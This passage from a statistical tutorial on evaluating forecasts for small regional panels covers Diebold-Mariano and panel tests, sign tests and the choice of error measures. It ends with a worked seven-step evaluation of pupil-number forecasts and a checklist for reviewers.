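| Region | Naive, one origin | Drift, one origin | Naive, five origins | Drift, five origins |
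|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 42 | 7 |
| B | 31 | 37 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| C | 4 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Drift now ranks first in region C as well, because three of the five test years come from the period of steady growth. A single split in year 6 tests the methods only on the decline. Neither result is wrong, but the single-split result depends more on what happened in years 7 and 8 than on the methods.

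Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a rolling origin makes data leakage easier, because each test year joins the training data as the origin advances. The forecaster therefore has to repeat at each origin every step that uses the data, including the choice of model.

Holding back more years for testing gives more forecasts to evaluate but leaves less data for fitting the earliest ones. With 15 years of data and at least seven for fitting, there are eight forecasts one year ahead, six forecasts three years ahead and only three forecasts six years ahead. Starting two years earlier adds two forecasts at each horizon, but the earliest forecasts are then based on only four yearly changes. A sensible minimum for fitting is the shortest history on which anyone would use these methods in practice.

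Forecasts several years ahead also overlap. A naive forecast made in year 6 for year 9 misses by the sum of the changes in years 7, 8 and 9, and one made in year 7 for year 10 misses by the sum of the changes in years 8, 9 and 10. The two errors share two of their three changes, so if yearly changes are independent, the correlation between the errors is 2/3. For forecasts made two years apart, it is 1/3. The average of eight consecutive errors is as uncertain as the average of three independent ones, and a single unusual year can distort three of the eight.

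### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test of whether one forecast is more accurate than another comes from *Comparing predictive accuracy* (1995), by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It uses the differences between the two forecasts' losses, which can be absolute or squared errors.

1. For each of the n test forecasts, subtract one method's loss from the other's to get a difference d(t).
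2. Average the differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate how much the differences vary. For one-year-ahead forecasts this is their variance, γ(0). For forecasts h years ahead, add twice the covariances between differences up to h − 1 years apart, because those forecasts overlap. Call the result V.
4. Calculate DM = d̄ / √(V/n).
5. Compare DM with a standard normal distribution. An absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

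Suppose that in another region the naive forecast's absolute error exceeds drift's by 5, −2, 7, 3, −3, 6, 1 and 4 people in eight successive one-year-ahead forecasts. The average difference is 2.625 people in favour of drift and the variance is 11.73, so DM is 2.625/√(11.73/8) = 2.17. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally accurate, is 0.03.

This overstates the evidence because step 5 treats the estimated variance as if it were exact. In *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed multiplying the statistic by

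√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and comparing the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. With eight forecasts, the factor is 0.94 one year ahead and 0.68 three years ahead. In the example, the statistic falls from 2.17 to 2.03 and the p-value rises to 0.08, so the difference is no longer significant. If the number of forecasts equals the horizon, as with six forecasts six years ahead, the factor is zero and the test can never find a difference.

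For forecasts one year ahead, the corrected test is the ordinary paired t-test, so it is easy to work out how consistent an advantage has to be to reach significance. The next table gives the smallest significant average difference, in standard deviations of the yearly differences.

| One-year-ahead forecasts | Smallest significant average difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
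| 8 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 |

With two test years, almost no realistic advantage of one model over another is large enough to distinguish from chance. Ebrahim and El-Kotory planned to use the Diebold-Mariano test on real series but dropped it because three forecast origins per series left it without power, even with a small-sample correction.

Five years can be enough to detect a very consistent advantage. With the five origins in the example panel, the corrected statistic in region A is 9.2 in favour of drift, with a p-value of 0.001. In region B it is 1.0 in favour of the naive forecast (p = 0.37), and in region C it is 0.8 in favour of drift (p = 0.47). So the data support drift in region A but don't establish which model is more accurate in the other two regions.

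The test assumes that one method's average advantage stays the same over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that it can lose power when the advantage changes. This may well happen in a region like C, where drift was better until growth stopped.

### Other tests for small samples

The variance estimate in step 3 can be negative when forecasts overlap. If the eight differences above had come from two-year-ahead forecasts, the covariance between neighbouring years would be −7.3 and V would be 11.7 − 14.6 = −2.9. The statistic would then be undefined, because its denominator would be the square root of a negative number.

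Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, describe two alternatives. One gives covariances less weight the further apart the forecasts are, which keeps the estimate from going negative, and raises the critical value to allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. If M is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall to zero, and b = M/n, the 5% critical value is

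1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

The critical value is 2.08 with 128 forecasts and M = 5, and 2.72 with eight forecasts and M = 2. The other alternative estimates the variance from the m slowest cycles in the differences and uses a t-distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Its critical value is 4.30 for m = 1 and 2.78 for m = 2. In both alternatives, the settings that best prevent false findings also make real differences harder to detect. According to Coroneo and Iacone, the alternative based on cycles performed better than the 1997 correction in simulations by Harvey and colleagues in 2017.

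These tests were built for small samples, but not for samples as small as most annual panels. The shortest application in the paper covers 44 quarters of European Central Bank survey forecasts, from 2006 to 2016. Part of the survey's apparent advantage over a no-change forecast disappeared under the new critical values.

With eight forecasts, using a higher critical value may not be enough to rule out a chance difference. In the two-year-ahead example, halving the weight on the covariance gives V = 4.4 and a statistic of 3.5, which is above the critical value of 2.72. But that result depends on a strongly negative correlation between neighbouring years, estimated from seven pairs. Overlap between the forecast periods would normally make that correlation positive.

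### Why MASE suits the test, and what that leaves open

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that only some losses suit the Diebold-Mariano test. The test statistic follows a normal distribution in large samples if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Squared errors, absolute errors and absolute scaled errors usually meet this condition. Percentage errors, sMAPE and errors divided by the naive forecast's error may not, because their denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

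Franses checked this with simulated data in which the outcome depends equally on two variables. Each of two models uses only one of them, so neither model is better. Each of the 10,000 runs used at least 1,000 observations to estimate the models and 1,000 one-step forecasts to test them. The DM statistic closely followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors but was far from normal for the other three losses.

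The simulations are a hard case for percentage errors because the outcome in both versions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 7, and so keeps crossing zero. Nobody should use percentage errors on such data. For a region whose population stays near 1,000, percentage errors have a finite mean and variance in practice. Franses also used a form of sMAPE without the M4 version's 200% limit, and that limit would have kept the variance finite. Each run has 1,000 forecasts, so the simulations don't show how any of these losses behave with eight forecasts.

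The argument also doesn't show that MASE is the right way to combine regions. Within one region, the test gives the same result for MAE and MASE because the scale cancels in the statistic. Across regions, the scale acts as a weight, and a ministry can't tell from a finite variance whether that weight is right.

### When twenty regions count as two

Testing more regions seems an easy way to make up for having few years. This works only if the regions provide separate evidence. Suppose the loss differences of N regions all have the same variance, and those of any two regions in the same year have correlation r. The average over the regions is then as precise as an average over

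N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent regions. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. It can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand regions would count as fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 regions count as about 4.2. The correlation that matters is that of the differences between the two methods' losses, not of the data. A recession that hurts both forecasts equally cancels out, whereas one that hurts only the method with a trend does not.

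In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasters whose loss differences share common shocks. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference in 5% of the samples.

| Units | Years | False findings, ignoring the shocks | False findings, allowing for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 48% | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 62% | 9% |
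| 100 | 10 | 80% | 8% |
| 20 | 30 | 60% | 7% |
| 20 | 100 | 57% | 6% |

A test that ignores the shocks gets worse as the number of units grows, because it counts each new unit as independent evidence. More years hardly help. The formula above predicts this. With the correlation of about 0.59 in these simulations, it gives an expected rate of false findings of 57% for 20 units.

For one-year-ahead forecasts, the test that allows for shocks is easy to carry out. The forecaster averages the loss differences over all units in each year and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the yearly averages, so the sample size is the number of years. With ten years, the test still produces false findings about twice as often as it should. Most of this excess comes from using normal critical values, which would give a false-finding rate of 9.6% even with ideal data, so the small-sample correction should remove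 most of the excess.

*Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) proposes a t-test on averages over blocks of time, which can be single years. The test remains valid if some years are more volatile than others, and in principle it needs only two blocks. But the blocks must be independent, and the average in each must be roughly normal. Having many units ensures that the averages are roughly normal only if no common shock dominates.

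In the example panel, the result of such a test depends on how the regions are weighted. With errors in original units, the five yearly averages give a t-statistic of 8.9 in favour of drift (p = 0.001), almost entirely because of region A. Dividing each region's errors by its average absolute change in years 1 to 3 reduces the statistic to 2.3 (p = 0.08).

### Counting wins

A sign test avoids the weighting problem by counting only which method wins in each unit. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning in any unit, and the probability that one of them wins in all N units is 2 × (1/2)^N. This is 0.25 for three units, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six units, a two-sided sign test therefore can't reach the 5% level, however large the wins are. With eight units, even seven wins and one loss give a p-value of 0.07.

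The sign test also assumes independent units. If drift forecasts are more accurate in six regions because one national boom continued for another year, those six wins provide little more evidence than one.

Qu and colleagues also describe a randomisation test, which keeps the size of each block's average but tries every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is further from zero than the actual total. This test has the same limit as the sign test. Qu and colleagues note that with fewer than five blocks, the result is significant at the 5% level only when the p-value is exactly zero. That happens whenever one method does better in every block. Even if the methods are equally good, the probability of this is one in eight with four blocks and one in four with three.

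This affects one of their results. They compared the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts with a simple model that predicts each year from the one before, using three blocks of time (before, during and after the global financial crisis). They describe the p-values, which are below 0.01, as very strong evidence for the Fund's forecasts. With three blocks, such a p-value means only that the Fund's forecasts were better in all three. Their pooled test is more convincing for the forecasts made each autumn for the following year, with a p-value of 0.01.

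### What panel tests find on real forecasts

Akgun and colleagues compared IMF and OECD forecasts of next year's economic growth for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. On average, the OECD's absolute error was 0.003 percentage points larger than the IMF's, but its squared error was 0.049 smaller. Neither difference was close to statistically significant. The loss differences had several common components, the largest of which swung sharply around the 2008 crisis.

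Separate tests for each country found a difference in absolute error at the 10% level in five of the 29, with some favouring the IMF and at least one favouring the OECD. Chance alone would produce about three such findings, so chance differences can easily be mistaken for skill.

Qu and colleagues compared 30 years of forecasts from the IMF and Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys private forecasters. For growth in 85 countries, they found no significant difference in accuracy in the pooled test at any of four horizons. For inflation in 86 countries, the IMF's forecasts for the current year were significantly more accurate.

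These panels are much larger than a handful of regions with eight years of data. Akgun and colleagues' smallest simulated panel has 10 units and 10 years, and Qu and colleagues' simulations start at 50 periods. The t-test on yearly averages is still usable for smaller panels, but there is little direct evidence on how well it performs on them.

### Trying many measures and reporting one

A p-value is valid only if the forecaster would have reported the test whatever its result. With five independent tests of equally good methods, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 23%. Accuracy measures are correlated, so using five on the same forecasts carries a smaller risk, but the forecaster also chooses the test years, the horizons and which units to leave out. Four measures, three ways of splitting the years and the option of dropping the smallest region already give 24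 possible comparisons.

The choice of groups can have the same effect. Akgun and colleagues found no significant difference between the IMF and the OECD when they divided the countries into the G7 and the rest. When they used an algorithm to group the countries by their loss differences, every test showed significant differences between the forecasters in the resulting groups. But their theory assumes that the groups are known in advance. Grouping countries by which forecaster did better will produce groups with different winners even if all the differences are noise.

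Comparing many forecasters has the same problem. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) developed tests that account for the possibility that the best of many forecasters was just lucky, and applied them to Bloomberg's surveys of economists. They found very little evidence that any individual could beat a simple average of the others' forecasts.

The simplest protection is to choose one main measure, one set of origins and one test before seeing any scores. Ebrahim and El-Kotory wrote down their methods, measures and hypotheses before they produced any forecasts, and recorded every later departure from that plan. But they did not set rules in advance for deciding whether a hypothesis had held, so they had to use their judgement.

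If several measures matter equally, the forecaster can divide the 5% significance level by the number of measures. With four measures, each test needs a p-value below 0.0125, which a sign test can't reach with fewer than eight units.

### What "no clear winner" can mean

A result that isn't significant may mean that two methods are about equally accurate or that there are too few data to tell. A confidence interval helps distinguish the two. In the example with eight forecasts, drift's average error was 2.6 people smaller than the naive forecast's, with a 95% interval from 0.4 people larger to 5.7 people smaller. Drift did better over these eight years. The data don't rule out that it is slightly less accurate than the naive forecast, but it may also be much more accurate, so it would be wrong to report that the two are equally accurate.

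Theta.log and THIMA.log are closer to a tie. They differ by less than 3% on both measures with either set of test years, and the model with the lower sMAPE changes from one set to the other. Few users would lose much accuracy by choosing either.

Calling two models "level" can hide a difference in their average errors. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe TimesFM-3 as statistically level with the classical methods on 101 monthly US series, although its mean MASE was 12% higher than automatic ARIMA's. Readers need both the test result and the size of the difference to judge whether it matters to them.

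A ministry still has to publish a forecast when the test doesn't show which method is better. Castle and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts of several methods, provided none is very poor. Averaging the naive and drift forecasts gives the half-trend forecast. In region A, where drift has a clear advantage, averaging would lose much of that advantage. In regions B and C, the five years of test results give no strong reason to prefer either method to the average.

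## A complete evaluation, from the data to the written report

Even when a test shows no clear difference between two methods, someone has to choose a forecast and explain the choice. The procedure below has seven steps. Steps 1 to 3 come before anyone scores a forecast, because a measure chosen afterwards can favour whichever method is already ahead.

### Step 1: State the decision and the target

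Suppose the figures in the example panel are pupil numbers, and each region's council uses its own forecast to plan teaching posts for the next two years. A miss of 20 pupils is twice as bad for a council as a miss of 10, forecasts that are too high are as bad as those that are too low, and the three councils matter equally. The forecasts should therefore target the median, and the evaluation should use absolute errors and give every region the same weight. Drift adds the mean past change, so it doesn't target the median exactly, and the report should mention this.

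The best measure would change with the decision. Pooled MAE would suit a single ministry that pays the same amount for every pupil. If the ministry could also move money between regions later, the error of the total would be more suitable. Pinball loss would suit a decision in which having one teacher too few is worse than having one too many.

Whether accuracy is measured on the total or on individual units can matter more than the error formula. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared methods for forecasting the monthly value of work ordered by 1,887 customers of a marketplace for field technicians. The company's existing method took the figure for the same month a year earlier and adjusted it for recent momentum. It ranked second of 19 methods on the company's total but 17th on individual customers. Individual customers' ups and downs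 largely cancel in the total, which leaves a smooth series that a simple method can follow. In a separate ranking of 25 methods on individual customers, weighting customers by volume moved the existing method only from 23rd to 20th, so differences in customer size explain little of the reversal.

They also tested a similar method on 304 monthly series of Australian tourism, which are smoother and probably more like regional statistics. The method ranked first of seven on the national total and last on the individual series, although only one of the other six methods was significantly better on the individual series. A panel of steady regions may therefore show a weaker effect.

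For some decisions, no accuracy measure is enough. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), an inventory benchmark of 38 methods, found that more accurate methods tended to provide lower service. The methods with the lowest MASE had little bias or forecast too low. Specialist methods for irregular demand forecast too high when there was no demand, which presumably left more stock on the shelf. An organisation whose main concern is running out of stock should also score shortages or their cost.

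### Step 2: Inspect the levels, zeros, trends and breaks

The forecaster should look only at the training years here, since the test years would reveal which measure suits which method.

| Region | Last training value | Average absolute yearly change | Change as a share of the last value | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 40 | 3.3% | Steady growth |
| B | 40 | 9.6 | 24% | Erratic, ends at its highest value |
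| C | 55 | 1 | 1.8% | Grows by exactly 1 every year |

The data contain no zeros, but region B is so small and variable that a single low year can dominate the MAPE. Region C's tiny scale would give its errors a very large weight in MASE. If region B had 4,000 pupils and changed by 3% a year, MAPE would be a reasonable choice.

Region B's last training value also makes the naive benchmark easier to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues show that an outlier at the forecast origin inflates the naive errors, so a method that ignores the outlier gets a misleadingly low relative error. A forecast equal to region B's training average, 26.3, would have an MAE of 17.3, compared with 31 for the naive forecast. Part of that improvement would come from the peak in year 6, not from any ability to foresee the collapse. Drift doesn't have this advantage because it starts from the same peak as the naive forecast.

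If a series has a break in the training years, the forecaster should check the records before any modelling. If a boundary change moved a village from one region to another, the forecaster should rebuild the earlier figures on the new boundary or start the series after the change.

### Step 3: Fix the origins, benchmark, main measure and weights

For the three councils, the plan could be as follows:

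- The forecast origin is year 6, and years 7 and 8 count together because the staffing plans cover both.
- The naive forecast is the benchmark.
- The main measure is AvgRelMAE with equal weights, and the other measures are checks.
- A method wins only if it stays ahead on the main measure after the removal of any one region.
- A second test uses one-year-ahead forecasts from years 3 to 7.

Hewamalage and colleagues likewise advise choosing one main measure and using others as a sanity check. The rule about removing regions is stricter than usual practice, but with three regions it takes almost no work to apply.

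With 15 or 20 years of data, several forecast origins should provide the main result, not just a check. For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation, which holds out randomly chosen parts of the data and trains on the rest, including later years. They recommend it only for models that predict each value from a fixed number of earlier ones and leave no pattern in their errors. The supporting theory also assumes that the series has no trend. Six yearly observations are too few to check these conditions, so it is safer to train only on years before the ones being forecast.

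### Step 4: Calculate the errors of each unit

Drift's relative MAEs are 0.14 in region A, 1.19 in region B and 1.38 in region C. A region with a naive MAE of zero would need a separate entry in the report. The forecaster should also keep the signed errors, because they show that both methods forecast too few pupils in region A in both years, which matters to a council that is short of teachers.

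Coding errors can be hard to spot at this stage because the wrong result may look plausible. Islam and Mohammed first found that their company's rule for choosing and averaging methods was much worse than always using the old method. They had divided the errors of the averaged forecasts by the benchmark's MAE, but those of the single methods by its RMSE, which was larger. When they used the same denominator for both, the rule closed 55% of the gap between the old method and the best choice with hindsight. Running a single method through the code for averaged forecasts can catch such a mistake, since its score should stay the same.

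### Step 5: Average the errors

The next table gives the scores over all three regions and both test years.

| Measure | Naive | Drift | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 35.0 | 17.5 | Drift |
| RMSE | 45.7 | 22.4 | Drift |
| WAPE | 7.9% | 3.9% | Drift |
| MAPE | 121% | 144% | Naive |
| sMAPE | 46.6% | 48.5% | Naive |
| MASE | 2.99 | 3.20 | Naive |
| AvgRelMAE | 1 | 0.617 | Drift |

Drift leads on the main measure and on four of the seven measures, but the count is not evidence in its favour. WAPE only rescales the pooled MAE, so leaving it out would make the count three to three without removing any information.

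If the councils had unequal numbers of test years, the plan's equal weights would still count each region once.

### Step 6: Check whether the result is robust

The next table leaves out one region at a time. Where a cell has two figures, the naive forecast comes first.

| Region left out | MAE | MAPE | MASE | AvgRelMAE of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0, 17.5 | 121%, 144% | 2.99, 3.20 | 0.62 |
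| A | 17.5, 21.3 | 179%, 215% | 3.61, 4.68 | 1.28 |
| B | 37.0, 7.8 | 6.7%, 5.8% | 2.88, 2.88 | 0.44 |
| C | 50.5, 23.5 | 178%, 210% | 2.49, 2.05 | 0.41 |

For each measure, removing one region is enough to change the full-panel result. Drift wins by MAE and AvgRelMAE only because of region A, and the naive forecast wins by MAPE only because of region B. The naive forecast's lead on MASE is even more fragile, because it loses to drift without region C and ties exactly without region B. Neither method therefore wins under the rule in the plan.

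The choice of test year matters much less. Drift's AvgRelMAE is 0.67 for year 7 alone and 0.58 for year 8 alone.

The one-year-ahead forecasts from five origins are kinder to drift:

| Measure, five origins | Naive | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| MAPE | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| MASE, scaled by changes in years 1 to 3 | 1.51 | 1.16 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1 | 0.52 |
| AvgRelMAE without region A | 1 | 0.93 |

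Drift now stays ahead on AvgRelMAE when region A is excluded, but only by 7% and only because of region C's steady years. The councils plan two years ahead, so this result is weak support for using drift outside region A.

With ten or more regions, the forecaster should also check the result by leaving out whole groups of regions with similar economies, such as all the mining districts. If a single shock hit all of those districts, leaving out just one would hardly change the result.

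### Step 7: Write the report

A table of the three regions' MAEs should accompany the verdict. For the example panel, the main paragraph could read:

> This evaluation compares the naive and drift forecasts of pupil numbers in three regions, using data up to year 6 and testing on years 7 and 8. The main measure, chosen before scoring, is AvgRelMAE with equal weights. On this measure, drift's errors were 38% smaller on average, but this advantage comes entirely from region A, where its MAE was 10 pupils against 70 for the naive forecast. Drift was less accurate in region B (37 against 31) and region C (5.5 against 4). The naive forecast is more accurate on MAPE, sMAPE and MASE for the full panel, and on every measure when region A is excluded. In one-year-ahead forecasts from five origins, drift was again much better in region A, while the differences in regions B and C were small. The results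 support drift for region A but do not show which method is better for regions B and C.

The recommendation in the paragraph is for one region because the councils don't have to use the same method. If a national office had to use one method everywhere, the writer would need to state that no method passed the test and justify the choice on other grounds, such as the consequences of a large forecast error in region A.

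For another panel, the same paragraph needs to state the data and units, the forecast origin and test years, the main measure and its weights (and, for MASE, the scale), the size of the difference, the regions that account for it, and any checks that gave a different result.

### Which measure suits which situation

| Situation | Measure | What it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total matters | MAE of the forecast total | Large regional errors can cancel and go unseen |
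| Every unit counts equally | AvgRelMAE with equal weights, plus the list of relative MAEs | One near-perfect forecast can dominate, and an unusual last training year distorts the benchmark |
| Values near zero | MAE of each unit, or RMSE if most values are zero | Units of different sizes remain hard to compare, and one spike can decide the RMSE |
| Strong growth | AvgRelMAE against the naive forecast, with drift among the methods | Almost any method with a trend beats the naive forecast, so a score below 1 proves little |
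| Flat series | MAE, reported separately from the panel average | The average no longer covers every unit |
| Unequal histories | AvgRelMAE over the same test years for all units | It cannot tell a weak method from one that had too little data to learn from |
| One test year | A list of each unit's absolute error | It cannot separate skill from the luck of that year |

A panel often fits several rows. The decision should determine whether the total or the individual units matter, and the state of the data then rules out measures that would fail. For example, if only the total matters in a fast-growing panel, the MAE of the total is still right, and the growth only affects which benchmarks to include.

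For organisations that insist on a percentage, Davydenko and Fildes recommend the geometric mean of the percentage errors instead of MAPE. The geometric mean works as long as no forecast is exactly right.

### Checklist for judging someone else's evaluation

These signs suggest that a result may depend on the measure:

- The report gives one measure, and the leading methods differ by only a few per cent.
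- One unit is much larger, smaller or steadier than the others, and there is no result without it.
- The mean and the median over units name different winners.
- Only the proposed method was trained to minimise the measure in the table. Hewamalage and colleagues complain of studies that score by MAE when every rival was trained on squared errors.
- The significance test and the ranking use different losses. In Islam and Mohammed's ranking, the machine-learning method LightGBM had a lower average RMSSE than the company's old method, but the test on pooled absolute errors found it significantly worse.
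- The result depends on a rule for outliers. In Davydenko and Fildes's product data, experts' adjustments raised the average ratio of MAE to mean sales from 0.36 to 0.37. After trimming 5%, the adjustments lowered it from 0.33 to 0.31.
- The main evidence is a plot of a few series. A naive forecast updated every year follows the data one step late and can look impressive.

A reviewer who suspects a problem should ask for the following:

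- *Unit-level errors.* The best version is a file with every actual value and forecast, from which the reviewer can recalculate any measure and leave out any unit.
- *The scale of each series.* By default, the MASE function in tidymodels, a collection of R packages, uses changes in the test data. On the example panel, this would give 6.42 for the naive forecast and 7.17 for drift. Region B would supply more than 80% of both totals because its figure changed by only 2 between the test years. In R's forecast package, the default is the training data, as Hyndman, in *accuracy.forecast*, explains. The package returns no MASE at all if the user supplies only a list of forecasts.
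- *The benchmark's own score.* A MASE of 3 is poor if the naive forecast scored 2 and good if it scored 5.
- *The software's treatment of zeros.* If an actual value is zero, Darts, a Python library, stops with an error when calculating percentage errors. According to R Documentation's *Mean Absolute Percent Error*, the Metrics package returns an infinite or undefined value. These failures are at least visible. In an example from scikit-learn's *mean_absolute_percentage_error*, a forecast of 0.1 for an actual value of zero produces a score of about 113 trillion. The Python package timesmith leaves out the zeros and returns an ordinary-looking percentage, so the reviewer should also ask how many forecasts the average includes.
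- *The formula for sMAPE.* The documentation of one library from Nixtla, a forecasting software company, gives a range of 0% to 100%. Another Nixtla library's documentation gives 0% to 200%, next to a formula that cannot exceed 100%. The naive forecast's sMAPE on the example panel is 46.6% on the longer range and 23.3% on the shorter one.
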